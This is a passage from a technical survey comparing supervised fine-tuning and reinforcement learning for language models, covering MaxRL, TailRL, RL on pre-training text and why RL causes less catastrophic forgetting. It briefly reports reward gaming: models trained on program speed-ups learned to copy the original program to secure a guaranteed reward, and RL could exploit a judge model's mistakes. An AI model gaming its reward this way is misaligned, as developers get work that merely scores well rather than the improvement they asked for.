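Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity in the other direction. They write the SFT gradient for a demonstration y* as an average over the model's own samples of

[1(y = y*) / π(y | x)] × ∇log π(y | x)

where 1(y = y*) is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. They treat the fraction as a reward and conclude that training with both SFT and RL comes down to the RL objective.

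The formula is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. This "reward" depends on the model's own probability, and its average is π(y*) × 1/π(y*) = 1 for every model, so no model can score higher than another. The derivation gets a nonzero gradient only because it treats 1/π(y*) as a constant when differentiating.

An ordinary exact-match reward, without the division, defines an RL objective that differs from SFT's. If the demonstrated answers to a prompt are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "I am not sure", with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives each answer with the same frequency. That model would match a randomly chosen demonstration 46 per cent of the time, whereas a model that always answers "Canberra" would match 60 per cent of the time and so earn a higher average reward. The two objectives have the same optimum only when each prompt has a single demonstrated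 response.

*GFT* (2026) describes SFT as a degenerate form of RL with a very sparse reward and high variance. This would be true of software that estimated the SFT gradient by sampling from the model. If the model gave a demonstration a probability of 0.01, about 99 samples in 100 would contribute nothing and the other would have a weight of 100. SFT software instead reads the demonstration from a file and gives it a weight of 1 each time, so it avoids this source of variance.

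### Losses derived from the comparison

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats the factor 1/π as a flaw, because it puts the most weight on the demonstrations to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Its remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the SFT loss by π and holds that factor constant during differentiation. The update then follows π ∇log π, which equals ∇π, so DFT maximizes the probability of the demonstrated text instead of its log-probability.

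In practice, DFT applies the factor to each token separately, because weighting by the probability of the whole response would almost stop learning. For example, a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Per-token weighting makes DFT equivalent to RL with an exact-match reward for each next token, given a correct prefix, so it still never trains on the model's own mistakes.

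The paper claims that DFT makes updates more stable and improves generalisation. But Li and colleagues point out that DFT is essentially the α = 1 loss in the family they tested, so their results, which were good on mathematics but poor on the letter puzzles, also apply to DFT.

Qin and Springenberg (2025) show that SFT maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective, using an inequality that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also sets out. Let π be the model's distribution over responses, let q be the distribution that produced the demonstrations before a filter kept the correct ones, and let u be the ratio π/q. The RL objective is the average of u over responses from q, with incorrect responses counted as zero. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, replacing u with that expression gives a lower bound. The only part of the bound that depends on the model is the average log-probability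 of the correct responses, which is the SFT objective.

The bound is exact when the model equals q, but it can be very loose elsewhere. Suppose q answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and no other answer is correct. If the model gives that answer with probability π, its pass rate is π and the bound is 0.6 × [1 + log(π/0.6)]. The bound is 0.84 when π is 0.9 and −0.48 when π is 0.1, although no pass rate can be negative.

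Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the demonstrations by π/q. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that weights each token and limits the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the weights were recomputed at every step and not limited, the update for each token would be ∇π/q, so this version also moves the objective from log-probability towards probability. In the paper's tests, it ended with worse results than a method that restrains SFT updates in the style of PPO.

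Wen and colleagues start from a similar comparison but choose the opposite weighting to DFT. They treat SFT as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, then replace the baseline with the model's current success rate. A demonstration for a prompt that the model solves 1 per cent of the time then has a weight of 0.99, whereas DFT gives a token with probability 0.01 a weight of 0.01. Viewing SFT as RL therefore does not determine whether training should emphasise hard or easy material.

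### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) starts from RL on tasks where a verifier returns 0 or 1. For each prompt, the pass rate p is the total probability of all responses that end in the correct answer. Ordinary RL maximises the average of p over prompts, while maximum likelihood would maximise the average of log p. Maximum likelihood is difficult here because computing p for a long response requires adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to the answer.

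Their method, MaxRL, uses a standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The power (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k samples all fail, so it equals 1 − pass@k, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Differentiating the series gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL optimizes only the first term of the series expansion of the log-likelihood. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.6, that term contributes −0.40 to a log-likelihood of −0.51. At a pass rate of 0.01, it contributes only −0.99 out of −4.61, so RL approximates maximum likelihood much less closely on hard prompts.

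By the log-derivative identity, ∇log p is also the average of ∇log π(y | x) over only the correct responses. MaxRL therefore samples N responses, adds up the gradients of the K correct ones and divides by K, whereas REINFORCE divides by N. If one of eight responses is correct, MaxRL gives its gradient a weight of 1 and REINFORCE gives it 1/8. If four are correct, MaxRL gives each a weight of 1/4 and REINFORCE still gives each 1/8.

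When all N samples fail, MaxRL makes no update. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the average update is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ∇log p = ([1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p) ∇p

Tajwar and colleagues prove that this is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples makes REINFORCE's gradient estimate less noisy but doesn't change its objective. With MaxRL, more samples also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

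The factor in front of ∇p is the weight that a prompt receives in training:

| Pass rate | RL | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, 8 samples | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With groups of eight, GRPO gives a prompt with a 1 per cent pass rate a weight of only about 2.6, because most groups contain no success. Unlike maximum likelihood, GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this is partly why pass@k falls after GRPO on datasets with many easy prompts, but they leave the question to later work.

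The version of MaxRL used in training also subtracts a baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by that average. When one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +7 and the others get −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. The baseline removes one term from the series, which reduces the weight at a 1 per cent pass rate from 7.7 to 6.8.

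MaxRL weights prompts differently from RL, but for any given prompt, its average update points in the same direction. In the earlier example with two correct wordings, maximum likelihood would divide every RL update by the pass rate of 0.6. The more common wording would still gain probability faster, so any benefit to diversity has to come from how MaxRL weights prompts relative to each other.

### MaxRL against GRPO

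Tajwar and colleagues ran four sets of experiments, with these results:

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs from ImageNet | ResNet-50, an image classifier | With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress |
| One million generated mazes | Transformer, 3 million parameters | MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128 |
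| GSM8K, up to 50 passes | SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes; MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and lost much less pass@k |
| About 50,000 mathematics prompts | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | MaxRL had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in 7 of 8 comparisons |

The ImageNet experiment tests the theory most directly, because the probability of the right label is known and the researchers could also train on the exact likelihood. The Qwen3 runs are more relevant to language models. On four mathematics tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when each was given one attempt, and it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k. A user benefits from needing fewer samples only with a perfect verifier to pick out the correct response.

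A developer does not always want a higher likelihood. Suppose an update raises the pass rate on one prompt from 1 to 2 per cent and lowers it on another from 90 to 50 per cent. The total log-likelihood rises by 0.11, but the average pass rate falls by 19.5 percentage points. Expected reward is the right measure for a product that gives each user one answer.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) weights each prompt by approximately p⁻ᵞ, where p is the prompt's pass rate. Setting γ to 0 gives RL, setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood, and higher values emphasise hard prompts even more. With γ = 2 and groups of eight samples, a group with one success receives an update scale 4.5 times that of a group with eight successes, even though a single success gives a noisier estimate. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on this noise, on the measure of success and on how easily each prompt's pass rate can change.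 The argument rests on theory and stylised examples.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

MaxRL requires a reward of 0 or 1. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend it to other rewards. They count a response as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold, and average the log-probability of success over all thresholds.

In the running example, "Canberra" earns 1, "I am not sure" 0.5 and "Sydney" 0. The model's chance of exceeding a threshold is 0.7 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0.6 for those above. RL maximises the expected reward, which is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.65. TailRL instead maximises the average of log 0.7 and log 0.6, which gives more weight to thresholds that the model rarely exceeds.

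Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on rewriting slow programs, with a reward of 0 for an incorrect program and a reward equal to the speed-up for a correct one. Before training, 2.1 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's programs were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the original program, which guarantees a reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL made more errors but reached an average reward of 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

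GRPO and RLOO were meant to maximise average reward, but TailRL achieved a higher average reward than either. Faster programs also score higher under the expected-reward objective, so GRPO and RLOO fell short because of how they searched. Changing the objective helped because it kept rare good programs in the samples long enough for the model to learn from them.

### One algorithm for every stage

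*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues) uses MaxRL to describe every stage of training as maximum likelihood. Each stage has a source of prompts and a target distribution over responses, and training lowers the cross-entropy from that target to the model.

| Source | Prompts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | General text |
| Mid-training | None | Selected text |
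| SFT | Instructions | Demonstrations |
| MaxRL | RL prompts | The current model's correct responses |
| REINFORCE, 0-or-1 reward | RL prompts, weighted by pass rate | The current model's correct responses |

In both RL rows, the target is the current model's distribution with the incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. As β approaches zero, the target of KL-penalised RL takes the same form, but with a fixed reference model's distribution in place of the current model's.

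When every stage's objective is written in this form, one program can train on corpus text, demonstrations and generated responses in the same batch. Corpus tokens get a weight of 1, prompt tokens and incorrect responses get 0, and correct responses get 1 divided by the group's pass rate.

In their first experiment, Song, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch. Training used 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles, and RL on new combinations of the puzzles' reasoning steps. Staged runs used these three in order, while unified runs mixed the solved puzzles into the end of pre-training and into RL. After equal numbers of RL updates, the best unified run was more accurate than the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any in training.

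Comparisons at equal total computation were more mixed. Unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training was more accurate in between. Staged training also gave better coverage for the same computation, except on the larger unseen puzzles, where unified training led at almost every budget. The researchers compared the best runs of each method, which probably favoured unified training because they tried more configurations of it. They tested six staged configurations, against five unified pre-training mixtures combined with various amounts of puzzle data during RL.

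A second experiment used a 760-million-parameter model and mixed general mid-training text into RL on mathematics, in proportions of up to 5 per cent. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, while coverage was highest with the largest proportions. Coding accuracy fell as the proportion rose, but after a further round of RL on coding, all the models trained on a mixture were more accurate at coding than the model trained in stages. At a proportion of 2 per cent, REINFORCE gave higher accuracy in mathematics than MaxRL but lower coverage, so MaxRL is not always better than ordinary RL.

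These results are stronger evidence for mixing data sources than for using a common objective. InstructGPT already combined RL with a separately weighted pre-training loss. When Song, Zhang and colleagues tried that design on the puzzles, it often did better than the shared loss on the larger puzzles used in RL training, but worse on the other two sets. The best coefficient varied between runs, so the main practical benefit of the shared loss may be that it needs less tuning.

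### Rewards on pre-training text

RL can be written as likelihood training, and the reverse is also possible. Several groups have used RL to train models to predict ordinary text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement pre-training (RPT). The model reasons in writing about a passage, then guesses the next token and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is correct.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the hard-to-predict tokens in 4,428 mathematics problems and their solutions. On the hardest tokens of held-out problems, the original model predicted 20.4 per cent correctly without reasoning, and the RPT model predicted 23.8 per cent correctly with reasoning. After further RL on other problems, the RPT model scored 58.3 per cent and the original model 52.7 per cent.

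A third model, which was given more ordinary next-token training on the same problems, scored only 13.0 per cent after RL. The next-token training may have made it less likely to reason before answering, which would make it a weak comparison.

RPT could not simply replace the pre-training loss. Like other exact-match rewards, its reward is highest for a model that always guesses the most likely next word, so the model would lose its estimates of how often other words come next. RPT also needs much more compute. Dong and colleagues sampled eight responses of up to about 8,000 tokens each for every token of text, whereas ordinary pre-training uses every token in a document in a single pass.

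Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought by how much it helps the model predict the next token:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ comes from a running average of the model's recent weights, without the thought in the context. If a thought raises the probability of the actual next word from 0.6 to 0.9, the reward is 0.41. On average, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so unlike RPT's reward, it depends on the whole predicted distribution. Only the thought's tokens receive a gradient, and training includes no ordinary next-token loss.

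For Qwen3-1.7B, the average score on tests of mathematics and science was as follows:

| Training | Before post-training | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Next-token prediction on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

The lead over continued next-token prediction shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 after post-training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. Most of the initial lead came from science, where next-token prediction had lowered the base model's score.

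Requiring the model to match the exact token is strict, since a writer could often have chosen another word. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train the model to predict the next sentence or a missing one, and a second model judges whether the meaning matches. After an initial round of SFT, their method raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent. Their main comparisons do not include next-token training on the same text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from RL. RL could also exploit the judge's mistakes, since the judge is itself a reward model.

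*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining imitation and RL. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to a known answer after generating its own reasoning. The gradient has two parts, a policy gradient for the reasoning and the ordinary SFT gradient for the answer.

This reward averages the log-probability of the right answer over lines of reasoning, whereas MaxRL averages the probability first and then takes the log. Suppose two equally likely lines of reasoning lead to the right answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average of the logs is −1.20 and the log of the average is −0.69. The average of the logs is lower unless every line of reasoning is equally likely to lead to the right answer, so this reward penalises unreliable reasoning more.

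On math problems with short answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that this reward did at least as well as a 0-or-1 reward and left the model much better at predicting the reference answers. On long answers that no program could check, it only matched SFT, and the models nearly stopped writing reasoning. Without that reasoning, most of the policy-gradient part disappeared, and training was close to plain SFT.

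### Where the equivalence stops

These equivalences concern the gradient at one moment and do not determine where training ends, because SFT has a fixed target while the RL target changes with the model. For the two correct wordings of "Canberra", the first RL target assigns probabilities of 0.833 and 0.167, and SFT on that target would end there. RL recomputes the target after each step, when the more common wording has already become more likely, which is why "It's Canberra" fell to about 3 per cent in the earlier calculation.

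Imitation also has no direct counterpart to penalising a bad response. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which penalising incorrect answers alone often performed as well as or better than standard RL. Averaged over all possible samples, a penalty of 1 for failure gives the same gradient as a reward of 1 for success, because the two scales differ by a constant. The updates can differ in individual batches, however. If all eight samples are the wrong answer "Sydney", a penalty lowers its probability, while a method that imitates only correct responses makes no update.

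The likelihood reading is less natural for rewards other than 0 and 1. Song, Zhang and colleagues represent REINFORCE with such rewards by a target that gives each answer a probability proportional to the model's probability multiplied by the reward. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, the target for the three answers about Australia's capital is 0.923, 0 and 0.077. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but the target becomes 0.727, 0.182 and 0.091, and the prompt's weight rises to compensate. They avoid this ambiguity by fixing the reward scale from 0 to 1, but the target still depends partly on that convention, whereas SFT's target is a property of the data.

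The source of the responses also matters, as it did when DPO and RL performed differently despite having the same optimum on preference data. MaxRL's weight on a prompt cannot exceed the number of samples. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, maximum likelihood would give the prompt a weight of 100,000, but MaxRL with eight samples gives it a weight of 8, and nearly every group of samples contains no correct response. A demonstration provides a correct response immediately, but it may differ from anything the model would have written, so learning from it can change the model's behaviour on other prompts more than learning from the model's own responses would.

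## What each method makes a model forget

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. In 2025 three groups reported that RL causes much less of it than SFT, and each gave a different explanation.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. For SFT they used demonstrations from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting as the drop in score on six unrelated tests, which covered areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

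The results of a single run of each method would depend heavily on the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Under RL, scores on the old tests barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT, those scores fell as accuracy on the new task rose, and in mathematics they fell sharply for even a small gain. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on the chemistry task with SFT.

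Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence KL(π₀ || π), averaged over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the model after. A developer can measure it without data from the old tasks.

Testing many candidates required hundreds of complete training runs, so they used a toy setting. A small network labelled images of handwritten digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A quadratic curve in each candidate explained the following shares of the variation in forgetting:

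| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original model \|\| fine-tuned model) | 96% |
| KL(fine-tuned model \|\| original model) | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 80% |
| Size of the weight changes, three measures | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 52–55% |

For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71 per cent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and point out that the curve's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this average cannot rule out a second cause.

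### Why RL stays close to the original model

A model can often solve a task perfectly in several ways, some much closer to its earlier behaviour than others. Suppose again that the original model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with 0.1 and "Sydney" with 0.4. The table lists three models that always answer correctly, with each one's KL divergence from the original, KL(π || π₀).

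| Fine-tuned model | KL from the original |
|---|---|
| Both correct wordings, in their original ratio | 0.51 |
| Always "Canberra" | 0.69 |
| Always "It's Canberra" | 2.30 |

SFT moves the model towards whichever wording the demonstrator chose. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that always answer correctly, the closest to the original model is the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. They also prove that the policy gradient converges to the closest such policy that the network can represent, provided that each round of training fully fits the correct responses from the previous round.

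Real RL takes only a small step each time, and the theorem also requires a kind of policy family that neural networks do not generally form. In the earlier calculation without a penalty, small steps let the common wording displace the rare one. That run ended with a KL of about 0.55, compared with a minimum of 0.46 for the same 1 per cent error rate. In this example, RL missed the closest solution but ended much nearer to it than SFT on the rare wording would have.

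If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should cause little of it when the demonstrations come from the solution closest to that model. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate that solution exactly and draw labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network produced the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as RL. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution a model ends up with, not on the algorithm that produced it.

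A further experiment, on the chemistry task, separated two features of RL: sampling from the current model and penalising wrong answers.

| | Correct responses only | Wrong responses also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from other models | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| The model's own responses | REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 imitates the model's own correct responses and ignores the rest. It had nearly the same trade-off as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Penalties for wrong answers therefore do not explain RL's advantage. But the fixed responses in this experiment came from another model and also stayed the same throughout training, so they differed from the model's own in two ways.

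### How fresh the responses must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, separated these two differences. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT demonstrations in the next table came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy on the new task and "loss" is the average fall on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

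| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

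Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instructions.

They also tried SFT on correct responses that the model itself had written before training, and the two smallest models still lost 3 to 35 points. This result is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, because those responses are samples from the perfect solution closest to the original model. They are the language-model equivalent of the digit labels that worked better than RL.

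This is probably because a few samples are enough to represent a distribution over ten labels, but not one over long texts. Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt and trained twice on the correct ones, which pushes the model towards those wordings. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

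SFT on new responses generated at the start of every pass matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. RL generates new responses at every step, but developers may get most of the benefit by doing so only once per pass.

Chen and colleagues also question whether KL predicts forgetting as well as *RL's Razor* claims. Across 18 runs with their two smallest models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. However, these runs combine tasks with very different KL values, which reached about 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 62 on the other tasks. When the correlation is calculated for each task using their published values, it is about 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks.

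Most of that agreement comes from the large gap between GRPO and SFT. Among the SFT runs alone, KL predicts forgetting less well. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model lost 35 points at a KL of 39 when it learned from its own old responses, and 29 points at a KL of 48 when it learned from the larger model's responses.

### Whether skipped updates explain the difference

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering datasets, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general test not used in training, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 per cent under SFT and rose to 48.3 per cent under GRPO.

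The SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of the RL runs, which may account for part of this gap. The model also learned less from RL than from SFT on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, it scored 41.3 per cent after RL and 62.2 per cent after SFT.

A later version of their paper, from June 2026, attributes RL's stability to the updates it skips when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward. RL therefore makes no update for prompts that the model always solves or always fails, whereas SFT trains the model towards the demonstration in both cases.

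The other experiments count against both parts of this account. Skipping prompts that the model never solved in sampling is not enough to prevent forgetting, because SFT on the model's own old correct responses also skips them and still caused severe forgetting. Nor is it necessary to skip prompts that the model always solves, since SFT on fresh responses and REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 both continue to update on them and caused little forgetting.

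GRPO also skipped fewer hopeless prompts than the explanation implies, because Lai and colleagues gave a tenth of the reward for correct formatting. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if all eight answers are wrong and only one has the right format, that answer gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. This may be why training on hopeless prompts alone raised accuracy at first and then lowered it.

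Removing the KL penalty lowered final average accuracy on the seven tasks only slightly, from 60.0 to 59.5 per cent. It also made training so unstable that it needed several restarts, and one score on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in an image fell by 12 points. The penalty doesn't explain why a model trained with RL retains the tasks it was trained on, but it may still protect other abilities.

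### A model with two modes

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. One distribution, p_old, stands for the model's existing behaviour and another, p_new, for the new task. The model mixes the two:

q = w p_old + (1 − w) p_new

In the simplest version, both components are already correct and training changes only the weight w. SFT on new examples alone minimises KL(p_new || q). If the two behaviours never produce the same output, this equals

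−log(1 − w)

which is zero only when w is zero. The best solution therefore discards the old behaviour completely, even though the model represents it perfectly. If w comes from a logit, the push on that logit is

(average probability that a new example came from the old component) − w

The first term is close to zero when the two behaviours are well separated, so the push is roughly −w. It weakens as w falls, so forgetting slows down. If we measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by their size, w starts at 0.75 and reaches 0.5 after 1.8 units, 0.1 after 12 and 0.01 after 104. A short SFT run can therefore stop long before it reaches the optimum.

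Replay, which mixes old examples into the training data, changes the optimum. If a share λ of the examples is old, the loss is lowest when the old weight w equals λ, so a mix with 10 per cent old data preserves an old weight of 10 per cent. The pre-training term in InstructGPT's objective worked on the same principle. In a test by Lai and colleagues with a smaller model and three tasks, 25 per cent replay reduced forgetting under SFT from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with 0.4 points under GRPO without replay.

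Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan model RL as minimising the reverse KL from the model to a target that contains both behaviours, where the old behaviour has weight α. At the optimum, the model's weight on the old behaviour, w, equals α. If the old component can move too, the gradient that would distort it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the two behaviours.

Replay also makes each batch more likely to contain old behaviour. If w has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 samples has a 53 per cent chance of containing none. Drawing 5 per cent of the samples from old data reduces that chance to 2 per cent. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same.

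These theorems support only a limited comparison of SFT and RL, because they give the two methods different targets. Forward KL to the two-mode target would also be lowest at w = α. RL with no KL penalty and a reward only for the new behaviour has an expected reward of 1 − w, which is highest at w = 0. In this theoretical model, the old behaviour is retained because the target includes it, and the direction of the KL does not change the optimum. The model therefore doesn't explain why RL without a penalty retained so much in the experiments.

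The direction of the KL divergence can still matter during training. Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, using only the new mode as the target. A model with one curve kept more of its overlap with the old mode under forward KL, while a model with two curves kept more under reverse KL. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new mode was far from anything the model already produced.

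The two-mode model also leaves out prompts. A real language model can answer chemistry questions in one way and ordinary requests in another. The two-mode model therefore fits best when training on one kind of prompt also changes the responses to others. After SFT on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on ordinary chat requests fell from 41.6 per cent to zero, which suggests that it had started to treat every request as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who found that a suitable prompt could recover apparently forgotten abilities.

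### Masking confident conflicts

Another way to limit the damage of SFT is to skip tokens that contradict a confident prediction. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.01 and another token 0.98. A gradient step of size 1 moves the distribution by a KL of 0.046. If the other 0.99 were spread evenly over 99 tokens instead, the same step would move it by only 0.007. The demonstrated token is equally improbable in both cases, but the step changes the distribution more than six times as much when the model is confident in another token.

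If KL divergence predicts forgetting, masking the tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the training target should prevent much of it while excluding few tokens from training. Some newer SFT methods already use the entropy of the prediction to distinguish these tokens from those where the model is uncertain. However, a confident prediction may be wrong, and masking then removes a token the model needed to learn, as with the improbable tokens in the letter puzzles.

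### Retention despite a larger KL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with RL. The RL model retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger.

They explain this by the model's internal circuits. An attention head moves information between tokens in the network, and they searched for the circuit of heads that determines the answers to chemistry questions. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 and included 52 per cent of the original heads, while the RL model's had about 296 and included 68 per cent.

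The network has about 576 heads, so random sets of these sizes would include 46 and 51 per cent of the original circuit. SFT's overlap is barely above chance. SFT may have rebuilt the circuit, or the search may find somewhat different heads each time. The circuits also belong to the new task, so they are indirect evidence about the abilities the SFT model lost.

The finding does not directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because that paper measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the tests of old abilities. The finding is stronger evidence against the older idea that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs shift on old tasks. RL continued from the SFT model, so it may also have repaired some of the damage SFT caused.

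### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from responses that a teacher model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies a target for each token, given what the student has written so far. The loss is the average over the student's own prefixes s of

KL(teacher(· | s) || student(· | s))

The push on each logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's. Pre-training uses the same formula, except that the target probability comes from the corpus instead of a teacher. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to the three answers about Australia's capital, and the student assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pushes are +0.3, −0.25 and −0.05.

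On-policy distillation trains a model on its own responses, as RL does, but with a detailed signal like that of SFT. This makes it useful for testing why RL causes little forgetting. If the reason is that RL's reward carries little information, on-policy distillation should cause as much forgetting as SFT. If the reason is that the model trains on its own responses, on-policy distillation should cause as little forgetting as RL.

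Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, ran such a test with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model. The new task was GSM8K, and the two retention tests were TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions, and part of MMLU. One SFT run was mild and another deliberately harsh, with a high learning rate and five passes. Each then served as a teacher. Scores are in per cent:

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
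|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| On-policy distillation from mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| On-policy distillation from harsh SFT | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

Mild SFT gained more than RL on the new task and forgot no more than RL did. So SFT does not have to cause forgetting, and the amount of training can matter more than the method. In the harsh run, performance suffered even on the new task, so learning more does not explain the forgetting.

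The student of the harsh SFT model outperformed its teacher on all three tests, which Nie takes as evidence that the source of the responses matters. If the student began as the undamaged base model, the retention scores are weaker evidence, because it could beat its teacher on MMLU simply by changing less. The gain on GSM8K is stronger evidence because the student scored higher than both its teacher and the base model. With the mild teacher, on-policy distillation had no benefit over SFT.

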